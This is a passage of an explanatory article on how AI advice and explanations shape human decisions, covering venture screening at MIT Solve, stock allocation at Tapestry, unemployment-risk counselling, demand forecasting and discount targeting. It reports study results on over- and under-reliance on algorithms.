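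Okoone reports agreement rates of 54% without advice and about 75% with either kind, which match those in the 2024 version. The researchers therefore probably reanalysed the same decisions using a different standard of quality, which would explain why narratives beat unaided screening in 2025 but not in 2026. That result seems to depend on how the researchers turned expert opinion into right and wrong answers, so it deserves some caution. A safer conclusion is that narratives did not clearly beat bare recommendations on quality in any of the three versions, although they took more effort to produce and read.

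Two details in the 2026 coverage are misleading. Okoone reports that people accepted the AI's recommendations 67% of the time overall, but in the 2024 version that figure includes screeners who never saw a recommendation. Both articles also describe the 228 evaluators as experienced, although more than two-thirds were students or recent graduates.

### Asymmetric compliance

Wright and Okoone both report that narratives made people especially likely to follow advice to reject, a pattern the researchers call asymmetric compliance. Compared with recommendations alone, narratives reduced false positives (submissions that a screener passes and the experts would have rejected) but substantially increased false negatives (submissions that a screener rejects and the experts would have passed).

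This can happen without any change in accuracy. Suppose, for example, that an AI recommends rejecting 100 ventures, and experts would agree about 60 of them. With the narrative, screeners reject 12 more ventures than they would with the recommendation alone, and the narrative is equally persuasive whether the AI is right or wrong.

| | Recommendation only | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ventures rejected | 36 | 42 |
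| Weak ventures passed (false positives) | 24 | 18 |
| Good ventures rejected (false negatives) | 14 | 20 |
| Good ventures passed (productive overrides) | 26 | 20 |
| Total errors | 38 | 38 |

The screeners make 38 errors with or without the narrative, but with it they make six fewer false positives, six more false negatives and six fewer productive overrides. About 52% of overrides are productive in both cases, so a manager who tracked only that share would miss these changes.

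The two errors have very different costs at this stage. If MIT Solve's screeners pass a weak venture, a judge spends time reading it but can still turn it down, whereas nobody looks again at a good venture they reject. Suppose a review costs $300, and one in twenty wrongly rejected ventures would have created $100,000 of value for the funder. Each false negative then costs $5,000 on average. In the example, using the narrative saves 12 reviews, worth $3,600, but loses $30,000 in missed ventures. Using it would still lose money if only one in 100 wrongly rejected ventures would have created that value.

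Funders don't see most of this loss, because they may never learn that a venture they rejected was good. Venture capital firms consider about 101 opportunities for every deal they close, according to a survey that Lane and colleagues cite, so nearly all of their decisions are rejections, and they reconsider few of them.

False positives matter more when judges have no time to spare, because each weak submission then takes attention from a stronger one. MIT Solve was close to that position, so the leniency screeners showed without AI advice was probably unsustainable. False positives also matter more at later stages, where they can waste an investment as well as reading time. Okoone reports that the researchers see a possible use for narratives in fraud detection and compliance checks, where a firm may want its staff to be cautious.

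According to Okoone, the researchers suggest that reasons to reject are more persuasive because of negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good. Rejecting a venture also commits no money and is easy to justify when the AI has already written the reasons.

But the asymmetry may be partly due to how the researchers set up GPT-4. Without advice, people already passed 78% of the submissions GPT-4 recommended, so there was little disagreement for a narrative to overcome, but they rejected only 24% of those GPT-4 rejected on subjective grounds. A lenient AI that recommended ventures people would normally reject might produce the opposite pattern, with narratives leading people to pass weak ventures. GPT-4 was stricter than the screeners throughout, so the experiment cannot separate negativity bias from the effect of that strictness.

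### Persuasion in place of checking

The researchers attribute the lost overrides to persuasive text taking the place of independent checking. A screener who would have opened the budget or looked for evidence of a prototype instead reads a coherent argument and feels the matter is settled. Psychologists call this feeling the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. In the 2025 version, screeners agreed with the AI more often when its narratives were more persuasive and its assessments were consistent across criteria. Such consistency is a poor guide to accuracy, because one misreading of the application could distort all five assessments in the same way.

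The narratives also don't show directly how GPT-4 reached its answer. GPT-4 generated the reasoning before the percentage, so the text did influence the score, but Lane and colleagues stress that the text is not a record of a decision process. Checking the reasoning requires going back to the application.

Screeners had two and a half minutes for each submission, but reading five 200-word narratives at 250 words a minute would take four. They spent about the same time on a submission in all three conditions, so any time they gave to the narratives came out of the time for the application itself. This fits the researchers' explanation, but part of the effect may be due to the time limit. Narratives might displace less checking at a fund that spends an hour on each venture.

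The researchers recorded mouse clicks for everyone except the MIT Solve staff and concluded that people who engaged more deeply with objective rejections overrode them more often, particularly when they saw a narrative. More precisely, the advice had less influence on people who clicked more. In the 2024 estimates, a screener who clicked five times and saw a narrative was about 32 percentage points less likely to pass such a submission than one who clicked as often but received no advice. Among screeners who clicked 15 times, this difference disappeared.

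For subjective rejections, where narratives changed decisions most, more clicking offered no such protection. The estimated influence of a narrative grew from 26 points at five clicks to 40 at 15, although this increase could be due to chance. The influence of a recommendation without a narrative grew from 14 points to 37, a statistically significant increase. Lane and colleagues suggest that screeners who were given no reasons looked for what the AI might have objected to and often came to agree with it. A closer look at a young venture will usually turn up some weakness, so a screener who starts from a recommendation to reject may find grounds for it.

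The number of clicks is a crude measure of how much a screener thought. The study did not assign screeners to click more, and those who already disagreed with the AI may have clicked around to find support. The count also does not separate reading the application from reading the AI's reasons. Rejecting an application takes an extra click to name the criterion, but this applies in every condition and so does not explain the differences between them. The data are consistent with checking protecting people against bad advice on questions of fact, but they give no reason to think it does so on questions of taste.

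A later laboratory experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), likewise found that narratives raised reliance somewhat without substantially changing accuracy.

### Applying the result elsewhere

Nobody yet knows which of the 48 ventures will succeed, so the experiment uses expert opinion to judge whether a screening decision is correct. Experts can all favour familiar kinds of proposal. If the four experts and GPT-4 rejected an unconventional venture that later did well, the experiment would still count the rejection as correct. It may therefore undercount the loss of unconventional ideas, which is the researchers' main worry.

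The evidence also comes from a single health competition. The finding that screeners complied more when given narratives rests on 17 submissions that GPT-4 rejected on subjective grounds, and a different set might have shown a larger or smaller effect. The screeners had no money at stake and were not choosing ventures they would have to work with.

GPT-4 is old by now, and a newer model might change the result in either direction. A better model should make fewer mistaken rejections, which leaves fewer errors to catch. It would probably also write better arguments for the mistakes it still makes.

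MIT Solve normally has two screeners judge each submission independently and meet if they disagree, so a good venture that one of them rejects can still get through. The experiment left out this safeguard, and AI advice could weaken it. Screeners rejected the submissions in the bottom row of the pass-rate table 24% of the time without advice, 44% with a bare recommendation and about 56% with a narrative. If two screeners decide independently at those rates, both reject a submission in about 6%, 19% and 31% of cases, and never meet to discuss it. The good ventures among those submissions get no second chance. A small fund with two partners could reduce the problem by showing the AI's advice to only one of them.

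A fund could also let the AI screen only on objective criteria, which Lane and colleagues suggested in 2024 to save work. But screeners working without AI passed 41% of the submissions that GPT-4 rejected on those criteria. Either people often overlooked problems such as a missing prototype or GPT-4 often made mistakes, and a fund would need to find out which before letting the AI reject submissions by itself.

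Okoone reports that the researchers now propose interfaces for subjective criteria that give reasons both for and against a venture, disclose the AI's uncertainty or invite the user to disagree. They have not tested these designs. Other experiments give more support to the change the screeners asked for, which is to record a provisional decision first. A fund could also hide the narrative until someone asks for it. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute* describes how people often turn away from available explanations, so many may never ask, but that may do little harm in this kind of screening.

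## Allocating stock at Tapestry

In a field study at Tapestry, a New York fashion group, staff were more likely to override a model they could understand than one they could not, and those overrides led to lower sales. At MIT Solve, by contrast, narrative explanations made screeners more likely to follow advice that they might have done better to override.

Tapestry owned Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman at the time. Its allocators decide how many units of each product to send to each store. A store that gets too few handbags runs out and loses sales, while one that gets too many holds stock that might have sold elsewhere. Tapestry is a large company with specialist staff, but someone with two shops faces the same task on a smaller scale when dividing a delivery of coats between them.

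### A readable rule and an opaque model

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, compared two models that advised the allocators. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, describes both in an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. For half of the decisions, the advice came from an interpretable model, a weighted moving average of the previous three weeks' sales:

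$$\text{forecast} = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + w_3 s_3$$

Here *s*₁ is last week's sales, *s*₂ and *s*₃ are those of the two weeks before, and the weights add up to one. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, an allocator can check on paper that a store that sold 12, 8 and 5 bags, counting back from last week, gets a forecast of 6 + 2.4 + 1 = 9.4.

For the other half, the advice came from a machine-learning model that looked for patterns in 16 weeks of sales and also used data on promotions and holidays. Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues identify it in *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty* as a recurrent neural network, which processes a series of figures in order. Tapestry was replacing the moving average with this model.

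Allocators accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often and made better decisions with it. When they overruled the moving average, stores ran out of stock more often, sold fewer units and took in less revenue. The paper's abstract and Brown's article give the direction of these differences but not their size. The abstract limits the finding to situations the allocators perceived as highly uncertain, which would include most decisions in a start-up.

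The interpretation of the sales results depends on the two models being about equally good, as DeStefano and colleagues say they were. If they were not, stores might have sold more with the opaque model simply because it forecast better. A model that accounts for holidays should have an advantage in December, so the two models could perform similarly overall but differ in some weeks.

### Overconfident troubleshooting

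The researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees (ten decision makers, two managers and two developers) to find out why the allocators preferred the model they couldn't follow. When the moving average produced a surprising number, allocators tried to work out why. They knew the rule and the sales figures, so they could usually construct a story that explained the number, and they often overrode it as a result. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, in which people reject a recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand the process behind it.

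In the example above, an allocator who expected to send seven bags might notice that last week's 12 sales pulled the forecast up. She assumes that a tour group came through, replaces the 12 with an 8, correctly recalculates the forecast as 7.4 and sends seven. If her guess is wrong and 12 customers want the bag again, the store misses five sales instead of the three it would have missed had she sent nine. With the opaque model, she might have had the same doubt but would have had no figure to change.

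Some overrides of this kind are useful. A three-week average ignores a promotion that starts tomorrow. If the store sold its last bag on Thursday, the 12 also understates how many customers wanted one. Someone who understands the rule can spot both problems, though people often miss the second. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* examines supermarket staff who order less fresh food than an automated system proposes, and focuses on censorship bias, the mistake of treating sales as demand after a product has sold out. A readable model is therefore most useful to people who have facts the model lacks and can tell those facts from guesses.

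### Peers as a rival explanation

The interviews also suggested a second mechanism, which DeStefano and colleagues call social proofing. The allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, and this made its recommendations easier to accept. People who are unsure what to do often follow others with similar experience.

It also makes the comparison harder to interpret. If allocators accepted, say, 50% of the moving average's recommendations and 70% of the opaque model's, the 20-point gap could come from the model's opacity, colleagues' involvement in building it, or both. Separating these effects would require two more groups, one with a readable model that colleagues had helped to build and one with an opaque model that they hadn't. The researchers attribute the higher acceptance to both. The opaque model was also newer, and allocators may have remembered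 years of bad forecasts from the moving average.

Altintas and colleagues' experiment avoids these problems, because everyone who received advice got it from the same algorithm and no colleagues were involved. In 2022 they recruited 609 people online to run an imaginary bread shop and decide how many loaves to order each day. In each of 30 rounds, most participants entered their own figure and then either kept it or switched to the AI's. Daily demand varied between 450 and 550 loaves for some participants and between 50 and 950 for others.

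| What participants could see about the AI | Followed the AI | Trust afterwards (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| General information only (black box) | 45.2% | 4.09 |
| Why it recommends what it does | 46.5% | 4.19 |
| How it calculates, step by step | 39.9% | 3.93 |
| Both why and how | 35.7% | 4.33 |
| Its total earnings beside their own | 48.2% | 4.84 |

People who saw both explanations followed the AI about nine points less often than those with the black box. Seeing only the calculation reduced use by about five points, a difference that could be due to chance. Altintas and colleagues suggest that people who could reproduce the calculation came to believe they could beat it, and call this computational overconfidence. Only 52 of the 609 participants earned more than the AI. Participants could have earned more by always following it, about 3% more when demand was steady and 27% more when it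 varied widely.

This makes it more likely that readability, and not only the colleagues, contributed to the Tapestry result. But the participants had no information about the shop that the AI lacked, so they had little chance of improving on its recommendations except by luck. A real baker who knows that the street will be closed on Saturday has good reason to order less than the AI suggests. Explaining why the AI recommended an order did no harm, which suggests that the harm came from inviting people to redo the calculation.

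### When an explanation contradicts experience

Explanations that reveal only part of the calculation can also lead to bad overrides. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment at a public employment service in the European Union between October 2019 and June 2020. Counsellors there judge whether each newly registered person is likely to stay unemployed for a year or more. A model gave them a risk score and a rating of low, medium or high, which they could keep or change. In three job centres, 79 counsellors also saw the six factors that SHAP ranked as most important, while 77 counsellors in three other centres saw only the score and rating. Both groups used the same model, so this comparison isn't complicated by a difference between models, as the Tapestry one is.

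Education stood out among the factors. The model tended to give people with a college education a higher risk of long-term unemployment, whereas counsellors tended to lower their ratings. The researchers inferred what the counsellors believed from these changes, without asking them directly.

The analysis covers 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. When the explanation did not list college education as a factor, counsellors who saw it were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who saw no explanation. When college education was listed, they were about 14 points less accurate than counsellors who judged similar cases without seeing the list.

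Wan and colleagues think the explanation drew attention to the factor that seemed wrong and away from the others. For example, a counsellor might see "aged over 56", "receives a social integration subsidy" and "college education" on the list. A college education looks like an absurd reason for a high rating, so the counsellor lowers the rating and gives too little weight to the other two factors.

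Most of the damage occurred when counsellors changed the rating. In cases involving college education, changed ratings were about 16 points less accurate than accepted ones among counsellors without explanations, and about 28 points less accurate among those with them. In other cases, the gap for counsellors without explanations was much larger, at 43 points. This suggests that the belief about graduates had some value, but that counsellors may have applied it less well once the screen presented the degree as a reason for high risk.

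The mechanism differs slightly from the one at Tapestry. Overconfident troubleshooting should leave people sure of their overrides, but counsellors who changed a rating after seeing the disputed factor were no more confident than those who changed one without seeing it. Those who kept the rating became slightly more confident. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that confidence also rose when the listed factors matched what counsellors already believed. An explanation can therefore make people surer of a mistake they share with the model.

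The researchers assigned explanations to whole job centres, three with them and three without, so some of the difference could come from the local job market for graduates. The experiment also overlapped with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Final assessments of these high-risk cases were about eight points more accurate in early 2020 than in late 2019, perhaps because more people stayed out of work than usual. If so, lowering a high rating was more likely to be a mistake than in normal times. Even so, there was no sign that explanations improved accuracy, with or without the disputed factor.

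### Showing a track record instead

The counsellors never learned which of their assessments had been right. An alternative to explaining how a model works is to show people only how well it has performed.

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in online experiments with 1,511 people. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event and estimated the chance that each would want a second date. They then saw the forecast of an AI that was right about 79% of the time, and they could revise their own estimate. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors behind the AI's forecasts, either in general or for that couple. Some received outcome feedback, meaning they learned after each couple what had actually happened.

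Outcome feedback moved people closer to the AI's advice by roughly 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts' effect was about half as large or less, and it was not reliable. But the extra reliance improved accuracy only a little. With feedback, participants' errors shrank by 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.05 in the second, and the second figure could be due to chance.

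This is partly because feedback made people's reactions more extreme. People moved past the AI's figure in 21% of cases with feedback, against 8% without. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, gives the example of someone who starts at 25%, sees a forecast of 50% and goes to 75%. With feedback, people also moved away from the AI's figure more often, in 7% of cases rather than 3%. They were more likely to do this after a case in which following the AI had made their answer worse. A shop owner who takes the AI's advice once and ends up with 30 unsold coats may likewise ignore good advice the following week.

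In Ahn and colleagues' data, people's errors kept shrinking as they moved past the AI's figure, up to about twice the change it suggested. Their measure favours bold forecasts because each couple either met again or didn't. A shop would not get this benefit from ordering twice the recommended increase in stock.

Altintas and colleagues tested a longer-term record by displaying the AI's cumulative profit beside the participant's own (last row of the table). This group reported trusting the AI more than any other group, but followed it only three points more often than the black-box group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also recruited this group four months after the others, so participants were not randomly assigned to it. As in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment with food photographs, people's stated trust was a poor predictor of their behaviour.

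Cumulative profit is still better to display than daily accuracy, because a good order often looks wrong. Suppose a loaf costs $1 and sells for $4, and demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 950. An unsold loaf loses $1 and a missed sale loses $3, so the most profitable order is 725 loaves, which covers demand on three days out of four and leaves bread unsold on those days. An order of 500, the average demand, looks more sensible but earns $1,050 a day on average, compared with about $1,162 for 725. In the experiment, people facing widely varying demand followed the AI less and less over the rounds. Altintas and colleagues suspect they judged it by how closely its recommendations matched each day's demand.

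The best support for this approach in real businesses comes from *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans' Inventory Ordering Behaviors?*, which reports two field experiments with managers who order stock. Information about the algorithm's performance improved their orders. Unfavourable information helped more than favourable information, which suggests that greater trust is not the only source of the benefit. With this information, managers both complied more and deliberated more. It was more useful for products with low sales and high uncertainty, which resemble much of what a young firm sells.

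### What a small firm lacks

Tapestry could ask respected allocators to help test its new model. A shop with three employees has no such experts, and the closest substitute is another shop owner who uses the same tool. That owner's recommendation may make the founder more willing to follow the tool's advice, whether or not the tool suits the founder's own customers. Social proof is useful only if the people who vouch for a model have checked it against results.

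The founder can check only the results, but a short record is unreliable. In the bread example, ordering 725 loaves is better than ordering 500 by about $112 a day, yet there is nearly a one-in-four chance that it would still be behind after seven days. After 30 days the chance falls to about 6%. A bakery places 30 orders in a month, but a boutique that restocks once a week needs seven months to place as many, and by then its range has probably changed. Combining the results for many products helps less than it seems to, because one rainy week can reduce the sales of all of them.

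A small firm can save time by running last year's sales through the tool before it buys, if the vendor allows this and the firm existed last year. Otherwise it can write down its own figure and the AI's for each order and compare them later. This comparison can mislead, because a real shop knows only how many loaves it sold, while the experiment's computer had data on how many customers would have bought. If the baker always orders 500, recorded sales never exceed 500, so the AI's larger order seems to waste another $225 of bread every day, and the better policy looks worse however long the baker keeps the record.

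The baker can avoid this by following the AI on alternate days and comparing the takings, or by noting when the shelf empties. Alternating takes longer to give a clear answer and means accepting some leftover bread.

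## Forecasting demand and targeting discounts

A person can improve on an algorithm's forecast by using relevant facts that are missing from its data, such as a street closure that nobody has entered into a bakery's ordering software. Researchers call these facts private information, even when they are publicly known.

### Two ways to combine forecasts

Most people who have two forecasts settle somewhere between them. Under naive advice weighting, they mix their own forecast and the algorithm's in the same proportion every time:

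$$F = wP + (1 - w)A$$

Here *P* is the person's forecast, *A* is the algorithm's, and *w* is the fixed weight on the person's. The better rule starts from the algorithm's forecast and changes it only for private information:

$$F = A + I$$

where *I* is the person's estimate of how much the private information adds or subtracts. If there is none, *I* is zero and the algorithm's forecast stands.

Suppose the algorithm forecasts sales of 100 picnic blankets and has no data on a local festival that will add 40. The planner knows about the festival and guesses 110. Averaging the two forecasts gives 105, while adjusting the algorithm's forecast for the planner's private information gives 140.

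The planner's guess is low because she worked it out from scratch and put ordinary demand at only 70. Averaging her guess with the forecast of 100 adds only half of the festival's 40 units and subtracts half of her 30-unit underestimate (100 + 20 − 15 = 105). In an ordinary week she guesses 70, so averaging makes a good forecast too low.

| | Algorithm | Planner | Equal weighting | Algorithm plus private information |
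|---|---|---|---|---|
| Festival week | 100 | 110 | 105 | 140 |
| Ordinary week | 100 | 70 | 85 | 100 |

No fixed weight on the planner's forecast works in both weeks. The festival week needs a weight of 4 to reach 140, and the ordinary week needs a weight of 0. Unless festivals fill more than three weeks in four, a fixed weight of 0 gives the smallest average error. Using it means ignoring the planner and running out of blankets at every festival.

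The usual measures of reliance don't reveal this problem. The planner moves halfway from her own figure to the algorithm's in both weeks, so her weight of advice is one half each time, even though she relies on the algorithm too much in the first week and too little in the second.

*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* reports three experiments on this habit. In the first, held online, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended towards giving those predictions a constant weight, whether or not they had valuable private information, and this raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

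### Listing what the algorithm uses

In the second experiment, the researchers tested feature transparency, which means showing people which data the algorithm uses. This cut prediction error by 25%. A shop's screen might show that a forecast uses the past 16 weeks' sales, the price and the dates of school holidays. The planner can then see that she should adjust the forecast for the festival, because it leaves out local events, but not for the school holidays, which it already includes.

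A list of the model's inputs works even when the algorithm is a black box, because it doesn't show how the model combines them. It therefore gives people nothing to recalculate, which avoids the problem with the readable model at Tapestry. The list also takes less work to provide, since a vendor can write it once, while a SHAP chart must be computed for every forecast. A chart that shows only the most influential inputs can also mislead a planner who is looking for gaps, because a missing item may be absent from the data or may just have had little influence that week.

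The third experiment went further by steering people away from weighing the two forecasts at all. They were to use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%. The 25% and 34% figures come from separate experiments, so their difference is a rough guide at best.

An interface can build this rule in by asking for the adjustment instead of a full forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, published in 2021, compares the two requests when an algorithm uses the answer. If the planner always put ordinary demand at 70, both would work equally well, because the software could learn to subtract 70 from a forecast of 110 and recover her adjustment of 40 for the festival. But people are inconsistent. If her estimate of ordinary demand varies between 60 and 80, the same festival produces forecasts from 100 to 120, and the software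 can't tell whether a higher forecast reflects a bigger festival or a higher estimate of ordinary demand. Asking only for the adjustment removes that source of error, though the advantage shrinks if her estimate of the festival's effect also varies erratically. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

A small firm can do this in a spreadsheet, with one column for the software's forecast, one for the adjustment and one for the reason. The method depends on a decent estimate of the adjustment. If the festival adds only 10 units, the order of 140 is 30 too many, and the crude average of 105 would have been closer. A founder facing her first festival has little evidence for her estimate, and the experiments on students and online workers can't show how well she would guess, but the spreadsheet gives her a record to use next year.

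### Counting the same evidence twice

The list of inputs also helps prevent the opposite mistake of adding something the forecast already includes. If the festival takes place every year and the algorithm uses sales from the same week last year, its forecast may already be close to 140. A planner who still adds 40 for the festival would then order about 180.

A related mistake in yes-or-no decisions is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose a shop owner is deciding whether to order a second batch of sun hats, and high and low demand seem equally likely at first. Last week's sales were strong, which is three times as common before a week of high demand as before a week of low demand. But rain is forecast, which is four times as common before a week of low demand. Together these give odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance of high demand, so she decides not to order. Her AI tool, which uses only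 last week's sales, then puts the odds at 3 to 1 and recommends ordering. She has already taken those sales into account, so the recommendation should not change her estimate. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by three again, gets 9 to 4, or 69%, and orders the hats.

In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) work out when this double counting leaves a person worse off than with no AI at all. Economists call treating overlapping evidence as independent "correlation neglect". The model is built mainly on how much evidence the person and the AI each have, what share of the AI's evidence the person already has (the overlap), and how the person combines the two sets of evidence.

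If a person ignores the overlap completely and gives the AI full weight, the model predicts harm only when the overlap is above 50% and the AI is weak. At 90% overlap, the person does better alone unless the AI has at least 80% as much evidence as the person. Once the AI has about 107% as much, it does better alone. The team is the most accurate only in the narrow band between these two levels. In part of the harmful range, a more capable AI does more harm because it gives the person more evidence to count twice.

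The predicted harm is small, though. By the paper's formula, someone who is right 76% of the time without the AI and gives it full weight at 90% overlap would drop to about 75% at worst. Someone who trusts the AI more than it deserves would lose more.

Kong and colleagues predicted the harm from a mathematical model, but news coverage, including Nour ITS's *Human AI Collaboration Can Backfire, MIT Finds* (2026), presented it as a finding. The data in the same paper point the other way. Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, an earlier experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers first answered alone, then saw the response of GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both now old models. Across 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%.

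These workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the ideal weight, and the data showed that they did not ignore the overlap completely. The researchers also estimated that the overlap was small, at about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At such a low level of trust, their model predicts harm only when the overlap exceeds about 86%. Distrust was the bigger problem with GPT-4o, the stronger model, since workers it helped got 85% right and it got 88% right alone.

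Better evidence of double counting comes from professionals, in a working paper on radiologists by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes its abstract. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and also failed to account for the correlation between the two. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these errors, it is best to give each case to either a person or the AI, and seldom to a person with AI help.

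Overlap is probably much higher in a small shop than in ChatBench, because the owner and the forecasting software both rely on last month's sales. When the owner is choosing a quantity, counting the same sales data twice may distort their certainty more than the figure itself. Two forecasts of 100 still average 100, but an owner who treats them as independent may be too confident in that figure and keep too little spare stock.

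*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026), MIT's own report on the research, suggests that an interface could display the model's uncertainty and prompt people to look for other sources where double counting is likely. Kong and colleagues did not test such an interface. They also recommend training AI to supply what people lack. A firm that buys ready-made software cannot do this, but it can choose a tool that uses data the firm's owner never looks at, such as web searches or sales in other towns. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) sets out a similar model, in which even a person who ignores the overlap always gains from the AI when the overlap is low.

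### What a readable discount rule costs

A person placing a stock order can adjust each forecast before acting on it. A shop that mails discounts to thousands of customers can't review every name, so its staff can apply what they know only by changing the rule that picks the customers, and they have to understand the rule to change it. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (Zhang, 2025) estimates how much profit a firm gives up by using a rule that people can understand.

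Zhang's definition of a comprehensible policy is strict, with three conditions:

- it is transparent, so people can easily follow its logic;
- it is complete, so the explanation is the whole rule and applies to every customer;
- it is conversational, so a sales assistant can say it in one sentence of at most five clauses.

The rule "Send a coupon to customers who live in Leeds and haven't bought anything for a month" would qualify, but a SHAP chart would not, because it summarises one output of a more complicated model. A long decision tree can be transparent and complete, but it is too long to recite at the till.

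The data come from a retailer that sold mainly electronics, from coffee makers to refrigerators. In a 2003 experiment with 176,961 households, it mailed a random half of them a coupon for $10 off their next purchase in the shop. Because the coupons were assigned at random, Zhang could estimate the profit that any rule for choosing recipients would have made in December by looking at the customers whose assignment matched the rule. Profit was 45% of sales, minus 37 cents for each coupon mailed, so a coupon was worth sending if it raised a customer's expected spending by more than 82 cents.

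To find a good one-sentence rule, Zhang turned about 150 facts about past purchases into clauses such as "bought nothing last November". A program picked the most profitable single clause, then added the best second clause, and so on. This shortcut may miss the best rule, but trying every three-clause rule would have taken more than three weeks. Under the resulting rule, coupons went to people who had bought a lot at Christmas over the past two years but had not spent heavily in spring, and to people who had spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

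Zhang compared this rule with several black-box models on the fifth of customers held back for testing. The best was a neural network trained to choose whom to target.

| Who gets the coupon | Expected profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Everyone | $2.42 |
| Readable rule that imitates the black box | $2.59 |
| Readable rule fitted directly to the data | $2.80 |
| Best black box | $3.03 |

The readable rule earned 23 cents (7.5%) less per customer than the black box, a loss Zhang calls the cost of explanation. It still earned 38 cents (16%) more per customer than mailing everyone.

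The second row of the table shows why Zhang fits the rule directly to the data. The common approach in XAI is to train a black box first and then fit a simple model to imitate it, which also reproduces the black box's mistakes. If the network has learned a chance pattern among people who buy school supplies, the imitation may use one of its few clauses on school supplies. The imitation in Zhang's test did include such a clause. A rule fitted directly to the data is chosen only to maximise profit, so it can't be less profitable than the imitation on the data used for fitting.

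On new customers, the direct rule earned 21 cents more than the imitation method. Some of that gap may be because the imitation method had to split its training data between the network and the copy, leaving less for each. Zhang puts the imitation's cost of explanation at 53 cents, but the profits in the table imply 44.

The 23 cents is uncertain. Each profit estimate has a standard error of about 25 cents, and Zhang reports that after three clauses the difference between the readable rule and the black box is not statistically significant. Luck may also have slightly inflated the neural network's result, since Zhang chose it because it earned the most on the test customers. Two of the other black boxes earned $2.78 and $2.70, slightly less than the readable rule. A firm whose vendor supplies an average black box might therefore lose nothing by using the readable rule instead.

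Surprisingly, the two policies sent coupons to mostly different people. Each targeted about 18% of customers, but only a third of those on the network's list were also on the readable rule's. Zhang thinks the retailer's customers did not differ much in how they responded to the coupon, which would let a simple rule do well. The network should have a bigger advantage with more varied customers or more data.

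### When a small firm should pay

A loss of 23 cents per customer comes to $2.3 million per campaign for a retailer with ten million customers, but $460 for a shop with 2,000. The shop might well pay more than $460 for software that builds and runs the black box. It also has far less data, which favours a simple rule. For most small firms, the readable rule is probably cheaper even before they count any benefit from explaining it.

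The study did not measure most of the benefits Zhang lists. Staff can learn a one-sentence rule in a minute and repeat it to a customer who asks why a neighbour got a coupon, so the customer learns how to qualify next time. The firm can check that the rule doesn't use information about a protected group, such as a religious group. An owner can also see what the rule overlooks, for example that a competitor has just closed and its customers are new to the list. The owner can then amend the rule for everyone and test the change, which is safer than overriding the rule for individual customers.

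Zhang also compares the lost profit with European fines, assuming a 10% chance of a 20-million-euro penalty for failing to explain. This is a poor guide for a small firm, because maximum fines are meant for serious cases and Zhang acknowledges that lawyers still disagree about how the right to an explanation applies.

A readable rule has drawbacks that the 23-cent figure doesn't include. If the rule is published, competitors can learn from it which customers are worth pursuing. Customers can exploit it too, and Zhang's analysis assumes that they don't. The retailer's rule rewards people who spent little during the last holiday promotion, so anyone who knew it would have a reason to spend less this year. It also excludes some people because they spend heavily in spring, which a sales assistant might find awkward to explain to a loyal customer. A firm that plans to publish its rule should choose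 one it would be comfortable defending, though this may reduce profit a little further.

The black box makes more sense for a young company with a large online customer base, frequent campaigns and no till staff to answer questions. Such a company should repeat the comparison on its own customers, because the retailer's figures are more than twenty years old and depend on postage costs. An emailed coupon costs almost nothing to send, so the main waste is giving discounts to people who would have bought anyway.

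A shop with 2,000 customers can't repeat Zhang's search reliably. Zhang tested the rules on about 35,000 customers, and the standard error was still about 25 cents. With 2,000 it would be roughly a dollar, even if the shop used all of them for testing, and a program that tried thousands of rules would mostly find flukes. The owner would do better to write a rule of one or two clauses from what she knows about her customers, and to withhold the coupon from a random share of those who qualify, as a comparison. After a year of monthly mailings, the error might be down to 30 cents per customer, which is small enough to detect a rule that loses a dollar on each customer but not one that loses 23 cents.

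## Approving loans with an optional explanation

A shop owner can easily see whether a one-sentence discount rule treats men and women differently. A loan officer using a black-box credit score has to open an explanation to find out, and may prefer not to know. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, which first appeared in November 2025 as *Preference for Explanations*, Chan (2026) tested whether people avoid explanations for this reason.

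### The loan experiment

Chan recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked them to act as loan officers for a private US lender. They read profiles of two real borrowers, which included race, gender, employment status and income. An AI rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. Participants could follow the AI and favour the low-risk borrower, or override it and treat both equally. The loans were worth $10,000, and the lender would act on the answers of a participant chosen at random.

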